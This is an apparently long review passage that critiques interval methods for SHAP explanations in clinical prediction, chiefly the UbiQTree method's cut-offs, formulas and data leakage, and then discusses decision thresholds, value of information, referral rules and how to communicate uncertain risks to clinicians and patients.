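These results are encouraging but limited. An interval can exclude zero and still miss the true attribution, so counting the intervals that exclude zero does not establish 95% coverage. In a related simulation with small samples, RuleSHAP failed to detect one predictor whose effect was purely curved. RuleSHAP's developers designed the tests, and the main one used a continuous outcome, although the method can also handle yes/no outcomes.

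Zhu and colleagues tested interval-valued SHAP by retraining their models on 100 bootstrap samples. For each patient, they ranked the predictors twice, once by interval width and once by the range of attributions across the retrained models. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees, where the bootstrap can change the structure that their method keeps fixed. Because a rank correlation ignores the actual widths, it could be perfect even if every interval were a tenth as wide as the bootstrap range.

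They also tried using the intervals to identify noise predictors, scoring each predictor by the smallest magnitude in its interval. In simulated data with five real predictors and 45 noise predictors, a real predictor outscored a noise predictor 83% of the time, compared with 82% for ordinary SHAP values. The simulation was repeated only five times, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

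*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides intervals with a mathematical coverage guarantee for how much a whole type of data, such as brain scans, reduces the prediction error for a patient. If adding a scan raises a patient's predicted risk from 0.30 to 0.50, the scan contributes 0.20 to the predicted risk whether or not the patient has the disease, but its effect on the error depends on the outcome. The squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25 if the patient has the disease and rises from 0.09 to 0.25 if not. A guarantee for the change in error therefore does not apply to SHAP values of the predicted risk.

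Developers can estimate the coverage of their attribution intervals by adapting the simulation for risk intervals. The true value becomes the patient's attribution under the true model, calculated against a fixed reference group. The simulation should include pairs of strongly correlated predictors, because a penalised model may split their shared effect very differently from the true model, even when it predicts the risk well.

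## Why a stable explanation is not confidence in a medical decision

Researchers sometimes use the width of an attribution interval to judge whether a hospital can act on a prediction. The clearest example is *UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025), a method for random forests from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. It sets cut-offs for the spread of a patient's SHAP values and assigns one range to automated decisions.

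### Resampling the trees of one forest

UbiQTree trains one random forest, with a separate bootstrap sample for each tree, and treats different selections of its trees as plausible versions of the model:

1. Measure each tree's accuracy on the patients left out of its bootstrap sample.
2. Turn these accuracies into base weights that add up to 1, with more weight for more accurate trees.
3. Draw a random set of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1. A setting called α controls how far the drawn weights stray from the base weights.
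4. Pick trees at random according to the drawn weights. These trees form a sub-ensemble.
5. Calculate the patient's SHAP values for every tree in the sub-ensemble and average them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, by default 500 times.
7. Report the mean, standard deviation and 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each attribution, along with its sign stability, the probability that its sign stays the same.

The odd correction in step 5 adds half the variance of the trees' SHAP values to their average. A variance is never negative, so the correction can only raise an attribution. If the trees' attributions for age average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the corrected value is −0.02 + 0.045 = 0.025, which reverses the sign. The corrected attributions also no longer add up to the model's output.

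### A test on length of hospital stay

Dubey and colleagues trained a forest of 100 trees on MIMIC-III, an American intensive-care database, to classify hospital stays as short (under three days), medium (three to seven) or long (over seven). On the 30% of records they held out, the forest had an F1 score of 94.7%, which, with the averaging they used, equals the share of stays it classified correctly.

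They then drew 30 sub-ensembles with α set to 0.5. For every group, the three largest attributions were for the counts of transfers within the hospital, clinical notes, and "callouts", when staff flag a patient as possibly ready to leave intensive care. The table gives the standard deviation of each attribution, with its sign stability in brackets.

| Predicted group | Transfers | Notes | Callouts |
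|---|---|---|---|
| Short stay | 0.133 (79.8%) | 0.104 (77.0%) | 0.065 (74.5%) |
| Medium stay | 0.133 (73.0%) | 0.101 (51.3%) | 0.148 (46.5%) |
| Long stay | 0.139 (66.0%) | 0.126 (47.8%) | 0.125 (51.7%) |

Dubey and colleagues use cut-offs to decide what action these standard deviations call for. A value of 0.1 or more "suggests model retraining", and a value from 0.05 to 0.1 "requires expert-in-the-loop verification". The range they give for automated decisions runs from 0.05 to 0.05, so they presumably meant values below 0.05. By these rules, eight of the nine attributions in the table call for retraining and the ninth for expert review. In the journal version, Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2026) report the same results for length of stay, but the inequality signs in the cut-offs are the wrong way round. They chose the cut-offs "based on experiments", but none of the experiments they report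 compares the quality of decisions above and below them.

The sign stabilities are hard to interpret because they seem to combine many patients, and Dubey and colleagues do not explain how. For one patient and 30 sub-ensembles, any share of sub-ensembles would be a multiple of 3.3%, and 79.8% is not. The figures also cannot be the share of sub-ensembles that agree with the majority, because that share would rarely fall below 50%. If Dubey and colleagues pooled all patients' attributions, the spread would include ordinary differences between patients, such as a higher attribution for people who moved wards more often.

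The test was still useful because it showed that the trees disagree about the direction of the callouts' effect. An ordinary SHAP chart would show callouts as a main reason for predicting a medium stay, but not this disagreement. Dubey and colleagues warn that hospitals should not trust the reasoning behind medium-stay predictions for resource planning or early discharge, and that SHAP values can make health professionals overconfident when choosing treatments.

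A wide spread is a good reason to distrust an explanation. A narrow spread is a much weaker reason to consider a decision safe, because that conclusion depends on several assumptions that UbiQTree does not test.

### What the sub-ensembles leave out

Unlike a full bootstrap, UbiQTree only reselects trees from a trained forest. This still captures some of the uncertainty from sampling patients, because each tree was trained on its own bootstrap sample. But the choice of predictors, the handling of missing values and the forest's settings stay the same.

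All the trees also learned from one hospital's patients, since MIMIC-III is a single-centre database (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Another hospital may move patients between wards more often or split its notes differently, and no selection of the existing trees could show how the attributions would change there.

The spread also depends heavily on α. If V is the variance of an attribution between individual trees, then for large sub-ensembles:

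variance across sub-ensembles ≈ V / (α + 1)

With α at 0.5, the variance is about two thirds of V, because a small α puts most of the weight on one or two trees. Two picks for the same sub-ensemble are the same tree about two times out of three. The interval therefore describes something close to single trees, although the prediction averages 100 trees.

A larger α keeps the weights close to the base weights, so the sub-ensembles resemble one another. Assuming sub-ensembles of about 100 trees, the spread for transfers changes roughly as follows:

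| α | Standard deviation | Action under the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.133 | Retraining |
| 5 | 0.07 | Expert review |
| 20 | 0.04 | Automated decisions |

Every row uses the same forest and the same patients. A larger α makes the reported spread smaller, although Dubey and colleagues associate a large α with high epistemic uncertainty. They also recommend a small α to focus on the most accurate trees, but each tree's average weight equals its base weight for any α.

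Retraining with more trees may not help either. The formula does not include the number of trees, so a forest of 10,000 would have about the same spread as one of 100, even though its average attributions would vary much less between training runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a better reason to retrain a model whose structure doctors have already studied is that new data from its use show it generalises poorly.

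### Stable attributions from a poor model

In two further tests, Dubey and colleagues predicted whether 4,024 women with breast cancer were alive or dead at follow-up, and sorted 200,100 ovarian cancer records into four risk groups.

| Test | F1 score | Standard deviations of the top attributions | Action under the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 94.7% | 0.065 to 0.148 | Retraining for eight of nine |
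| Breast cancer survival | 84.4% | 0.031 to 0.034 | Automated decisions for all |
| Ovarian cancer risk | 55.7% | 0.012 to 0.056 | Automated decisions for ten of twelve |

Under the cut-offs, the highest-scoring model would need retraining, while the lowest-scoring one could mostly make automated decisions. The comparison is a little unfair because the ovarian attributions came from a second forest whose accuracy Dubey and colleagues do not report. This is also a problem because the intervals describe a different model from the one tested.

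The F1 score of 55.7% may also be worse than it looks, because about 60% of the ovarian records are in the "no risk" group. If the score is the share of correct predictions, as in the other two tests, labeling every record "no risk" would have scored higher. The paper does not specify which kind of average it used, and 55.7% would be a better result under another kind.

A standard deviation can be small because the attributions are small. If a predictor's attribution averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, it meets the cut-off of 0.05, but it is unclear whether the predictor raises or lowers the output. Something like this probably happened with the ovarian data, where sign stability ranged from 21.2% to 55.8%. Dubey and colleagues noticed the inconsistency, but their cut-offs use only the standard deviation.

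In the breast cancer test, sign stability was 96% or higher for all three top predictors, so the explanations were stable by both measures. They could still be wrong, because all the trees can share an error, for instance if a hospital records a diagnosis only in patients who are already very ill.

### Whether the ovarian cancer data are real

Dubey and colleagues describe the ovarian dataset as patient records collected between 2019 and 2024, and cite an upload to the data-sharing site Kaggle. The four risk groups contain 119,965, 40,092, 30,068 and 9,975 records, almost exactly 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the total.

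Every count is within half a standard deviation of the value expected if a program had assigned the labels at random with those four probabilities. Real disease groups rarely have such round shares. This is strong circumstantial evidence that somebody generated the labels, though a data provider could also have selected real patients to reach roughly those shares.

Alcohol, socioeconomic status and menstrual history had the largest attributions in the high-risk group. If a program produced the labels, those attributions describe that program's rules or chance patterns in its output, and are not evidence about ovarian cancer.

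### Counting events during the stay being predicted

The top three predictors in the length-of-stay test (transfers, notes and callouts) have a more basic problem, which is that they describe events during the stay whose length they are used to predict. Dubey and colleagues define transfers as the number of times a patient moves within the hospital during the stay, and notes as the number staff record during the admission or intensive-care stay. MIT, which maintains the database, lists transfers as bed-to-bed movements that include admission to and discharge from intensive care.

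These counts therefore grow during the stay whose length the model is supposed to predict. If staff write six notes a day, a patient who stays for two days ends up with 12 notes and one who stays for 20 days ends up with 120. A forest can identify the long stay from the number of notes, and the count may be important in every sub-ensemble. But neither patient has any notes at admission, so the stable attribution is useless to a doctor who wants to know then how long the patient will need a bed.

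Dubey and colleagues removed length of stay itself from the predictors but kept a variable for death in hospital, which is also unknown until the stay ends. Developers call it leakage when information about the outcome gets into the predictors in this way.

The leakage may be more direct than it appears from the definitions. Courtemanche-Martel, in *Understanding Patient Hospital Stays*, used an extract of MIMIC-III that records many interactions with staff as daily averages. Dubey and colleagues may have used the same extract, although they describe the columns as counts. A daily average is a total divided by the length of stay, so a patient with two transfers and an average of 0.2 a day must have stayed for ten days.

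To predict length of stay from information available at admission, Courtemanche-Martel dropped every variable that staff can only observe later. Logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting (which, like XGBoost, builds trees in sequence) were then not much more accurate than random guessing. The length-of-stay groups were different, with cut-offs at five and ten days, so this result is not directly comparable with the 94.7%. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the 94.7% came from information about events during the stay.

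Developers could use such counts legitimately by fixing the time of prediction. A model that runs 24 hours after admission can include the notes from those 24 hours if it predicts only the remaining length of stay.

### Attribution and causation

An attribution describes how a model uses a predictor, not what would happen if a doctor changed it. For example, if a model predicts longer stays for patients with more notes, a hospital could not send patients home sooner by writing fewer notes.

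The mistake is easier to make with predictors that doctors control. In the breast cancer test, the number of lymph nodes examined was one of the top three predictors, with a sign stability of 96.0%. The count depends partly on how much tissue the surgeon removes, and surgeons may remove more when they suspect that the cancer has spread. A higher count could then be associated with worse survival even if removing the nodes did no harm. A low count might also mean that the pathologist missed some nodes.

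A surgeon deciding how many nodes to remove needs to know how survival would differ between the options for the same patient. A randomised trial can estimate this difference, and so can an observational study that accounts well for why surgeons removed more nodes from some patients than from others. Drawing more sub-ensembles cannot provide that estimate, because they all learn from the same associations.

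### From a spread in SHAP values to a decision

UbiQTree reports a spread for each attribution but none for the predicted risk. The attribution spreads can't be used to measure uncertainty in the risk, because attributions can change in ways that offset each other and leave the risk the same, and a change in the base value can shift the risk without changing any attribution.

The cut-offs also don't account for how close a patient is to a decision threshold. Suppose doctors treat at a risk of 0.10, and only the attribution for age varies between model samples. The ranges in the table extend two standard deviations on either side of the predicted risk.

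| | Patient at 0.09 | Patient at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the attribution | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Range of the risk | 0.01 to 0.17 | 0.46 to 0.94 |
| Do the model samples agree on treatment? | No | Yes |
| Action under UbiQTree's cut-offs | Automated decision | Retraining |

The rule reverses the two cases. The first patient's decision is a close call that deserves a doctor's attention, while the second patient would get the same treatment for any value in the range.

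A decision also depends on how much good the treatment would do and how much harm it might cause. The 0.05 cut-off doesn't depend on either, so it is the same for ordering another blood test as for removing an ovary.

### Tree randomness labelled as aleatoric uncertainty

UbiQTree splits the variance of each attribution into parts that Dubey and colleagues call aleatoric, epistemic and entanglement. The aleatoric part is the average variance between the trees within a sub-ensemble. Those trees differ because training gives each one its own bootstrap sample and a random choice of predictors at each split. This variance does not measure chance in patients' outcomes. Once we fix the model, the patient and the reference patients, an attribution is an exact number, so it has no aleatoric uncertainty.

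Suppose every tree gives a patient a risk of 0.50 and the same attributions. The outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but UbiQTree's aleatoric part is zero. Now suppose every tree gives a risk of 1, half of them because of creatinine and half because of urea. The forest predicts the outcome with certainty, but the aleatoric part is large.

*Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning* applies the usual entropy split to tree ensembles, so its aleatoric part does describe the patient's outcome. A developer who instead relied on UbiQTree's "aleatoric" label might conclude that the uncertainty it marks cannot be reduced, although limiting tree depth could well shrink it.

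The formula behind the split is also wrong. The standard law of total variance has two terms. If φ is an attribution and D is the training data:

Var(φ) = average of Var(φ given D) + variance of (average φ given D)

The first term is the variation from retraining on the same data, and the second is the variation between datasets. Dubey and colleagues have three terms, where f is a fitted model:

Var(φ) = average of Var(φ given D) + variance of (average φ given f) − covariance of (average φ given f) and (average φ given D)

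The paper describes the second term as the effect of sampling different data, but its formula for that term holds the model fixed instead of the data.

We can check both versions with four models. Suppose two training datasets are equally likely. Training on the first gives an attribution of 0.1 or 0.3, and training on the second gives 0.5 or 0.7, each with equal probability. The variance of the four attributions is 0.05.

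| | Standard law | UbiQTree's formula |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second term | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Entanglement | None | −0.04 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the second column, each fitted model has only one attribution, so averaging it over datasets changes nothing and the second term is the whole variance. The proof wrongly replaces a difference between two variances with a covariance. In this example, the difference is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, but the covariance is 0.04.

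The published algorithm calculates a different entanglement term, the covariance between each sub-ensemble's average attribution and its variance. If the attributions are in percentage points, this term is in cubed percentage points and cannot be added to the other two, which are in squared percentage points. The sum also has no need for a third term when the sub-ensembles are of equal size, because the average variance within them and the variance between their averages already add up to the total variance.

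In the results, "entanglement" refers to a third quantity, the correlation across predictors between the size of an attribution and its spread. For length of stay, this correlation was 0.84, 0.89 and 0.69 in the short, medium and long groups. Dubey and colleagues interpret these values as a serious lack of trustworthiness in the explanations. Much of the correlation is unavoidable, because a predictor that the trees hardly use has attributions near zero in every sub-ensemble, so those attributions cannot vary much. Dividing each standard deviation by the average size of the attribution would make the comparison fairer.

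UbiQTree also borrows from Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows evidence to support a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them. Belief is the evidence that definitely supports a range of values, and plausibility is the evidence that could support it. Dubey and colleagues propose human review when the gap between the two is large. But each tree gives one exact attribution, so none of the evidence is ambiguous. If 70 of 100 trees give a positive attribution and 30 a negative one, the belief and plausibility of "positive" are both 0.70, so the gap is zero. The published formula produces a gap only because it counts each tree twice, once under "positive" or "negative" and again under "either".

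These errors do not affect the standard deviations in the length-of-stay test, which come from simpler calculations. But the errors make the three parts unreliable for deciding whether more data would make an explanation more stable.

### Other proposals and what clinicians would do

Fan (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that medical AI should combine explanations with uncertainty estimates, so that clinicians can judge when to rely on a model and when to seek another opinion. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) object in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* that existing methods treat the two separately. The UbiQTree group has since turned to explanations of image models in *UbiQVision* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025).

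For health records, Fan proposes confidence intervals over the predicted risk rather than over the attributions, which avoids the main problem with UbiQTree. Fan also describes a surgeon who wants to know whether the uncertainty comes from too few similar patients in the data, a flaw in the image or variation between models. An interval across sub-ensembles mostly covers variation between models.

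Dubey and colleagues did not test UbiQTree with clinicians, so their results do not show how doctors would use its intervals. Doctors might find a wrong prediction more persuasive if a narrow interval makes its explanation look precise. They might also reject a correct prediction because the interval is wide, even if the explanation is unstable only because the model can use either of two blood tests.

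An experiment could measure both effects by randomly assigning doctors to see the predicted risk alone, with its own interval, with attributions, or with attributions and their intervals. All the doctors would assess the same patients. Some of the predictions would be badly wrong, including some with very stable attributions. The main result should be how often each group follows the wrong predictions and overrides the right ones. Asking doctors how much they trust the model would be a poor substitute, because an explanation could raise trust equally in right and wrong predictions.

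### Good uses for attribution intervals

Attribution intervals are most useful to developers, who can use them to find problems before doctors see the model. If the sign of an attribution changes between model samples, the software should not report to a doctor that the predictor raised the patient's risk. Reselecting trees from one forest is a quick first check because it requires no retraining. Developers should look more closely at any explanation that fails this check, and they still need to run the full bootstrap on any that passes.

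The spread can also reveal predictors that substitute for one another. Transfers, notes and callouts all tend to increase with the length of the stay, so different trees may use different counts for the same information. Adding the three attributions within each sub-ensemble would test this. For short stays, their standard deviations were 0.133, 0.104 and 0.065. If the attributions varied independently, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. A much smaller standard deviation would mean that the forest consistently relies on how much happened during the stay, and that only the split among the three counts is unstable.

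Attributions can also expose data problems. When the top three predictors are counts of events during the hospital stay, the developer should check when the hospital knows each value. The developer can then remove every predictor that is unavailable at the time of prediction and measure how far accuracy falls. A narrow interval around an attribution does not rule out this problem, because a predictor that leaks the outcome may have a large and very stable attribution.

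A related method explains the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction, in order to find gaps in the data. *Uncertainty explanation of artificial intelligence models by SHAP* (2026) uses SHAP values to divide a model's uncertainty among the predictors, and tests this on house prices and satellite images. Features that rarely appeared in the training data led to greater uncertainty. If this also works for medical records, the explanation for a heart attack patient in shock should identify shock as the main source of the wide interval around the risk, and the developers would know which patients to recruit next.

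## Deciding and communicating when the risk is uncertain

A doctor often has to choose a treatment even when the interval around the patient's risk is wide. The average risk over the model samples determines which option is best given current information. The spread matters for deciding whether to get more information first.

### How benefits and harms set a threshold

Let g be the gain from treating a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and h the harm of treating one who would not. At a risk of p, treatment has an expected gain of pg and an expected harm of (1 − p)h. These are equal when p = h/(g + h), which is the decision threshold t. A man whose threshold for a prostate biopsy is a cancer risk of 0.05 implicitly counts a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.95/0.05 is 19. At a threshold of 0.10, the ratio is 9.

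Many tools in use have no such reasoning behind their thresholds. Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 of them in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Of the tools that sorted patients into groups, only 35 came with an explicit rule, and 17 of those used an arbitrary cut-off.

Net benefit puts gains and harms on one scale. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the usual formula for n patients:

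net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

True positives are the treated patients who needed treatment, and false positives are the treated patients who did not. The unit is the gain from treating one patient who needs it. A treated patient with a risk of p is a true positive with probability p and a false positive with probability 1 − p, so the expected net benefit of treating that patient is:

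p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

If not treating is worth 0 and treating someone certain to have the event is worth 1, then treating a patient with risk p is worth (p − t)/(1 − t), where t is the treatment threshold. When the model samples disagree about p, averaging this value across them gives the same result as using the average risk, because the formula is linear in p. Suppose patient A has a risk of 0.30 in every sample, while patient B has a risk of 0.05 in half of them and 0.55 in the other half. Both have an average risk of 0.30, so at a threshold of 0.20, treating either is worth 0.10/0.80, or 0.125.

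The spread does matter to a hospital that plans for many patients at once. Among 100 patients like A, about 30 will have the outcome. Among 100 like B, the number will be about 5 or about 55, because the same error affects all of them. A ward with 35 beds would have room for the patients like A who have the outcome, but perhaps not for the patients like B who do.

### A biopsy decision that depends on the average

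In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley and colleagues show how averaging over model samples can change a decision. In their example, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted logistic regression gives him a risk of 0.051, so he would have the biopsy. The average over the bootstrap models is 0.047 (the median is 0.043), which would lead him to decline it. Riley and colleagues prefer the average because the fitted equation does not account for uncertainty in its coefficients. They expect such reversals mainly in people whose risk is close to their threshold and whose distribution of risks across the models is heavily skewed.

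Their argument is sound for draws from a posterior distribution, whose average is the expected risk given the model, the prior and the data. It is weaker for a bootstrap, where the original model's estimate of 0.051 stands in for the true risk. The refitted models average 0.004 less, which suggests that this way of building a model tends to underestimate the risk for men like him. The standard bootstrap correction for bias would therefore raise the estimate to about 0.055, and he would have the biopsy after all. But such corrections also add noise, so no one estimate is always best.

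The choice of whether to biopsy makes little difference here. The net benefit of a biopsy is about 0.001 if the risk is 0.051 and −0.003 if it is 0.047. Among 1,000 such men, the wrong choice would do about as much harm as missing one to three cancers.

### What the spread adds

Suppose the doctor could learn patient B's exact risk before deciding whether to treat. There is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.55, in which case treatment would be worth 0.35/0.80, or 0.4375. Otherwise the risk is 0.05, and the doctor would not treat, which has a value of 0. The average value is 0.219, compared with 0.125 for treating B without knowing the exact risk, so learning it is worth 0.094. Learning patient A's exact risk is worth nothing, because the model samples already agree.

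The value for B depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Best choice for B now | Net benefit now | Net benefit if the risk were known | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Treat | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0 |
| 0.20 | Treat | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.094 |
| 0.30 | Either | 0 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 0.40 | Do not treat | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's two possible risks, 0.04 and 0.60, are on the same side of the threshold, so the doctor would make the same choice whichever was right. Disagreement between model samples is worth resolving only if doing so could change the decision.

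The zero for patient A is only the value of knowing A's risk given the predictors already in the model. If an unmeasured biomarker would show, with equal probability, that A's real risk is 0.05 or 0.55, measuring it is worth the same 0.094. A doctor therefore cannot conclude from a narrow interval that further tests are pointless.

A doctor can rarely learn B's exact risk during a consultation, because that would take data on many more people like B. The doctor can usually order a test or ask a colleague, and either is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the cost and the delay. Riley and colleagues describe a man with a 0.005 risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he may reasonably decide against further tests. A healthy man of 40 with the same estimate and interval has more to gain from early detection, and might want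 another test because his risk could be as high as 0.10.

One simple summary is the share of the distribution on each side of the threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest that a split such as 60% below and 40% above might justify seeking more information. *Estimating uncertainty when providing individual cardiovascular risk predictions* (UCC-SMART Study Group, 2024) likewise proposes using the probability that a patient's risk is below a treatment threshold. Its Bayesian model, built on data from 8,355 people with cardiovascular disease, gave 95% credible intervals with a median width of 5.3 percentage points, but 17% of people had intervals at least 10 points wide.

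This share is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how far the risks are from the threshold. If half of a patient's model samples give a risk of 0.19 and half give 0.21, the split at a threshold of 0.20 is 50/50, the same as for patient B. But knowing the first patient's exact risk would be worth only 0.006, about a fifteenth of its value for B.

### Deciding now and calling for research

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to use a model at all. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. Past journeys suggest a 70% chance of arriving on time with one bus and 67% with the other, and the difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the bus with the 70% chance, because they cannot withhold judgement and ignoring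 the data would amount to flipping a coin.

Their medical example is a hypothetical model for high-grade prostate cancer, tested on 600 men. At a threshold of 0.10, its net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying every man. The difference of 0.01 is equivalent to sparing nine men in 100 a biopsy without missing any more cancers. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. To have a good chance of statistical significance, a study would need four or five times as many men at this threshold, and about 12,000 at a threshold of 0.075. At 0.05, even 250,000 would probably be too few. Vickers and colleagues argue that if hospitals insisted on significance, they would delay useful models and patients would do worse on average.

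They would use the model even if the confidence interval included clear harm, but they would then also call for more validation data. They warn against calling for more research automatically, because money spent on one question can't be spent on another, and because opponents of tobacco and pollution controls used such calls to delay action.

This argument is strongest for a doctor with a patient in the room. A hospital deciding whether to install software can often wait, and it would have to pay to reverse its choice. The hospital should still choose the option with the highest expected value after including that cost, but that option may be to wait.

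Researchers can judge whether a study is worth its cost by extending the calculation for patient B to every patient the model would be used for. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) defines the expected value of perfect information as the average net benefit lost by estimating the model from a finite sample. No study provides perfect information, so *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) defines the expected gain in net benefit from a validation study of a given size. Researchers can multiply that gain by the number of patients affected and compare the result with the study's cost. The calculation includes only the uncertainty represented in the model samples, so an error they share will make further research look less valuable than it is.

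### Sending uncertain cases to a clinician

Some developers would automate the clear cases and refer the rest to a clinician. In the chemotherapy study, Fanconi and colleagues tried this with a threshold of 16%, the rate of emergency visits and admissions in their data. The model could classify a patient automatically if the predicted risk was more than one standard deviation from 16%, which was true for 72% of patients. When they required the whole 95% credible interval to lie above or below 16%, the share classified automatically fell to 54%. With other thresholds and definitions of uncertainty, it ranged from 28% to 93%.

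The data don't determine which of these rules is right. Neither a threshold equal to the outcome rate nor a choice between one standard deviation and a 95% interval necessarily reflects benefits and harms. If a 95% interval only just crosses the threshold, about 2.5% of the distribution lies on the other side, so Fanconi and colleagues go too far when they write that patients whose range crosses the threshold are likely to be misclassified.

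An interval that crosses the threshold also does not by itself justify withholding treatment. Patient B's risks fall on both sides of 0.20, yet treating B is worth 0.125 and not treating is worth 0. If the whole interval had to lie above the threshold, patients who resemble few others in the data would need a higher predicted risk to be treated. The patient in shock might then go untreated, while another patient with the same predicted risk of 0.24 but a narrow interval would be treated.

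Referral avoids this only if the clinician makes a real decision and has information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looks or what an unrecorded scan showed. It would be better to refer patients when the expected gain from a review exceeds its cost. This rule would exclude people whose risk is precisely estimated and very close to the threshold, because either choice is about equally good for them.

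Groups with wider intervals will be referred more often. If every patient had the median standard deviation for their group (6.5 percentage points for Black patients and 3.9 for White patients), the one-standard-deviation rule would refer Black patients with predicted risks from 9.5% to 22.5%, but White patients only from 12.1% to 19.9%. Whether this hurts Black patients depends on what referral involves. A prompt review by an experienced oncologist could be better than an automatic decision. If referral means another appointment, a lost day's pay or a two-week wait, more of that burden falls on patients from groups with the least data. Developers should therefore report referral rates, waiting times and final decisions for each group, as well as the model's accuracy.

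### When a model withholds its prediction

Simulations of referral usually assume that clinicians who receive no prediction decide as they would have without any software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician assessed nine patients who had been in hospital with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing, and chose treatments. The first three cases included no AI predictions. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while 134 saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of any prediction that was likely to mislead.

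The results below are for 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Conditions missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy. But compared with working without AI, clinicians missed more conditions, though this difference was not statistically significant, and failed to give needed treatments 35% more often, which was significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this.

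The study probably overstates how well referral would work in practice. The researchers picked the withheld predictions by hand, knowing which were wrong, and no uncertainty estimate could do that so accurately. The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the differences. Still, the assumption that withholding a prediction has no effect on clinicians' decisions now looks doubtful. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* depends on that assumption, because it simulated suppression using clinicians' decisions from past records, made when no software was deferring to them. In the simulation, suppression beat clinicians working alone when the model was better than they were, and at least did not make decisions less fair.

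### Whether patients should see the interval

Riley and colleagues want models to come with uncertainty estimates, partly because the patient group members they heard from generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable the figure could have been. This person thought that an interval might have led to different treatment, and that making patients aware of the uncertainty was "ethically mandatory".

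According to Riley and colleagues, however, Kattan and Gerds oppose presenting uncertainty about a risk estimate because it may often be an unnecessary complication. A 30% risk already leaves the patient's outcome uncertain, and uncertainty about the 30% itself is harder to explain. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration advises caution because such uncertainty can be upsetting and difficult to understand, and because nobody has established the best way to communicate it.

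The two sides partly agree. Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing every patient an interval by default, and their Ewing sarcoma contributor accepted that some families would not want one. Decision theory partly supports each side. The average risk is enough for choosing between treatments today, so many patients lose little if they never see the interval, but a patient considering a second opinion or another test needs to know how uncertain the estimate is. A sensible practice is to give the interval to the doctor every time, and to the patient on request or when it could affect what they do next.

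The effective sample size may be easier to discuss than an interval. Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a prediction is "effectively based on X people with similar age, sex, and disease stage". They expect that if the statement mentioned only age and other illnesses, a patient might ask whether any of those people were women, which is a useful question. This wording is imperfect because the effective sample size is not a count of real people.

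### Experiments with displayed uncertainty

Few experiments test what happens when people see an interval around a patient's risk. Of the 130 tools that Gray and colleagues reviewed, 68 showed only a probability, and the review cites six that gave confidence intervals. Only one developer had tested how an "unsure" output affected decisions. Most of the recent evidence comes from related problems.

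*To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* showed members of the British public two videos of a doctor discussing either a headache or a change in bowel habit. In one video the doctor expressed more uncertainty about the diagnosis. Of 111 participants, 71 (64%) preferred that version, but it made people more worried. Three quarters of the participants had a degree and two thirds were over 50, so other patients might respond differently.

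A plain-language statement of how certain the evidence is may help readers more than an interval does. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports parallel randomised trials in Norway and the United States, in which people read about a study of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In the American trial, adding such a statement raised correct understanding from 21% to 37%, so most people who saw it still misjudged the evidence. In the Norwegian trial, the estimated rise was 10 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 25.7. Among Norwegians who did not get the statement, 46.5% answered correctly with a margin of error and 42.5% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

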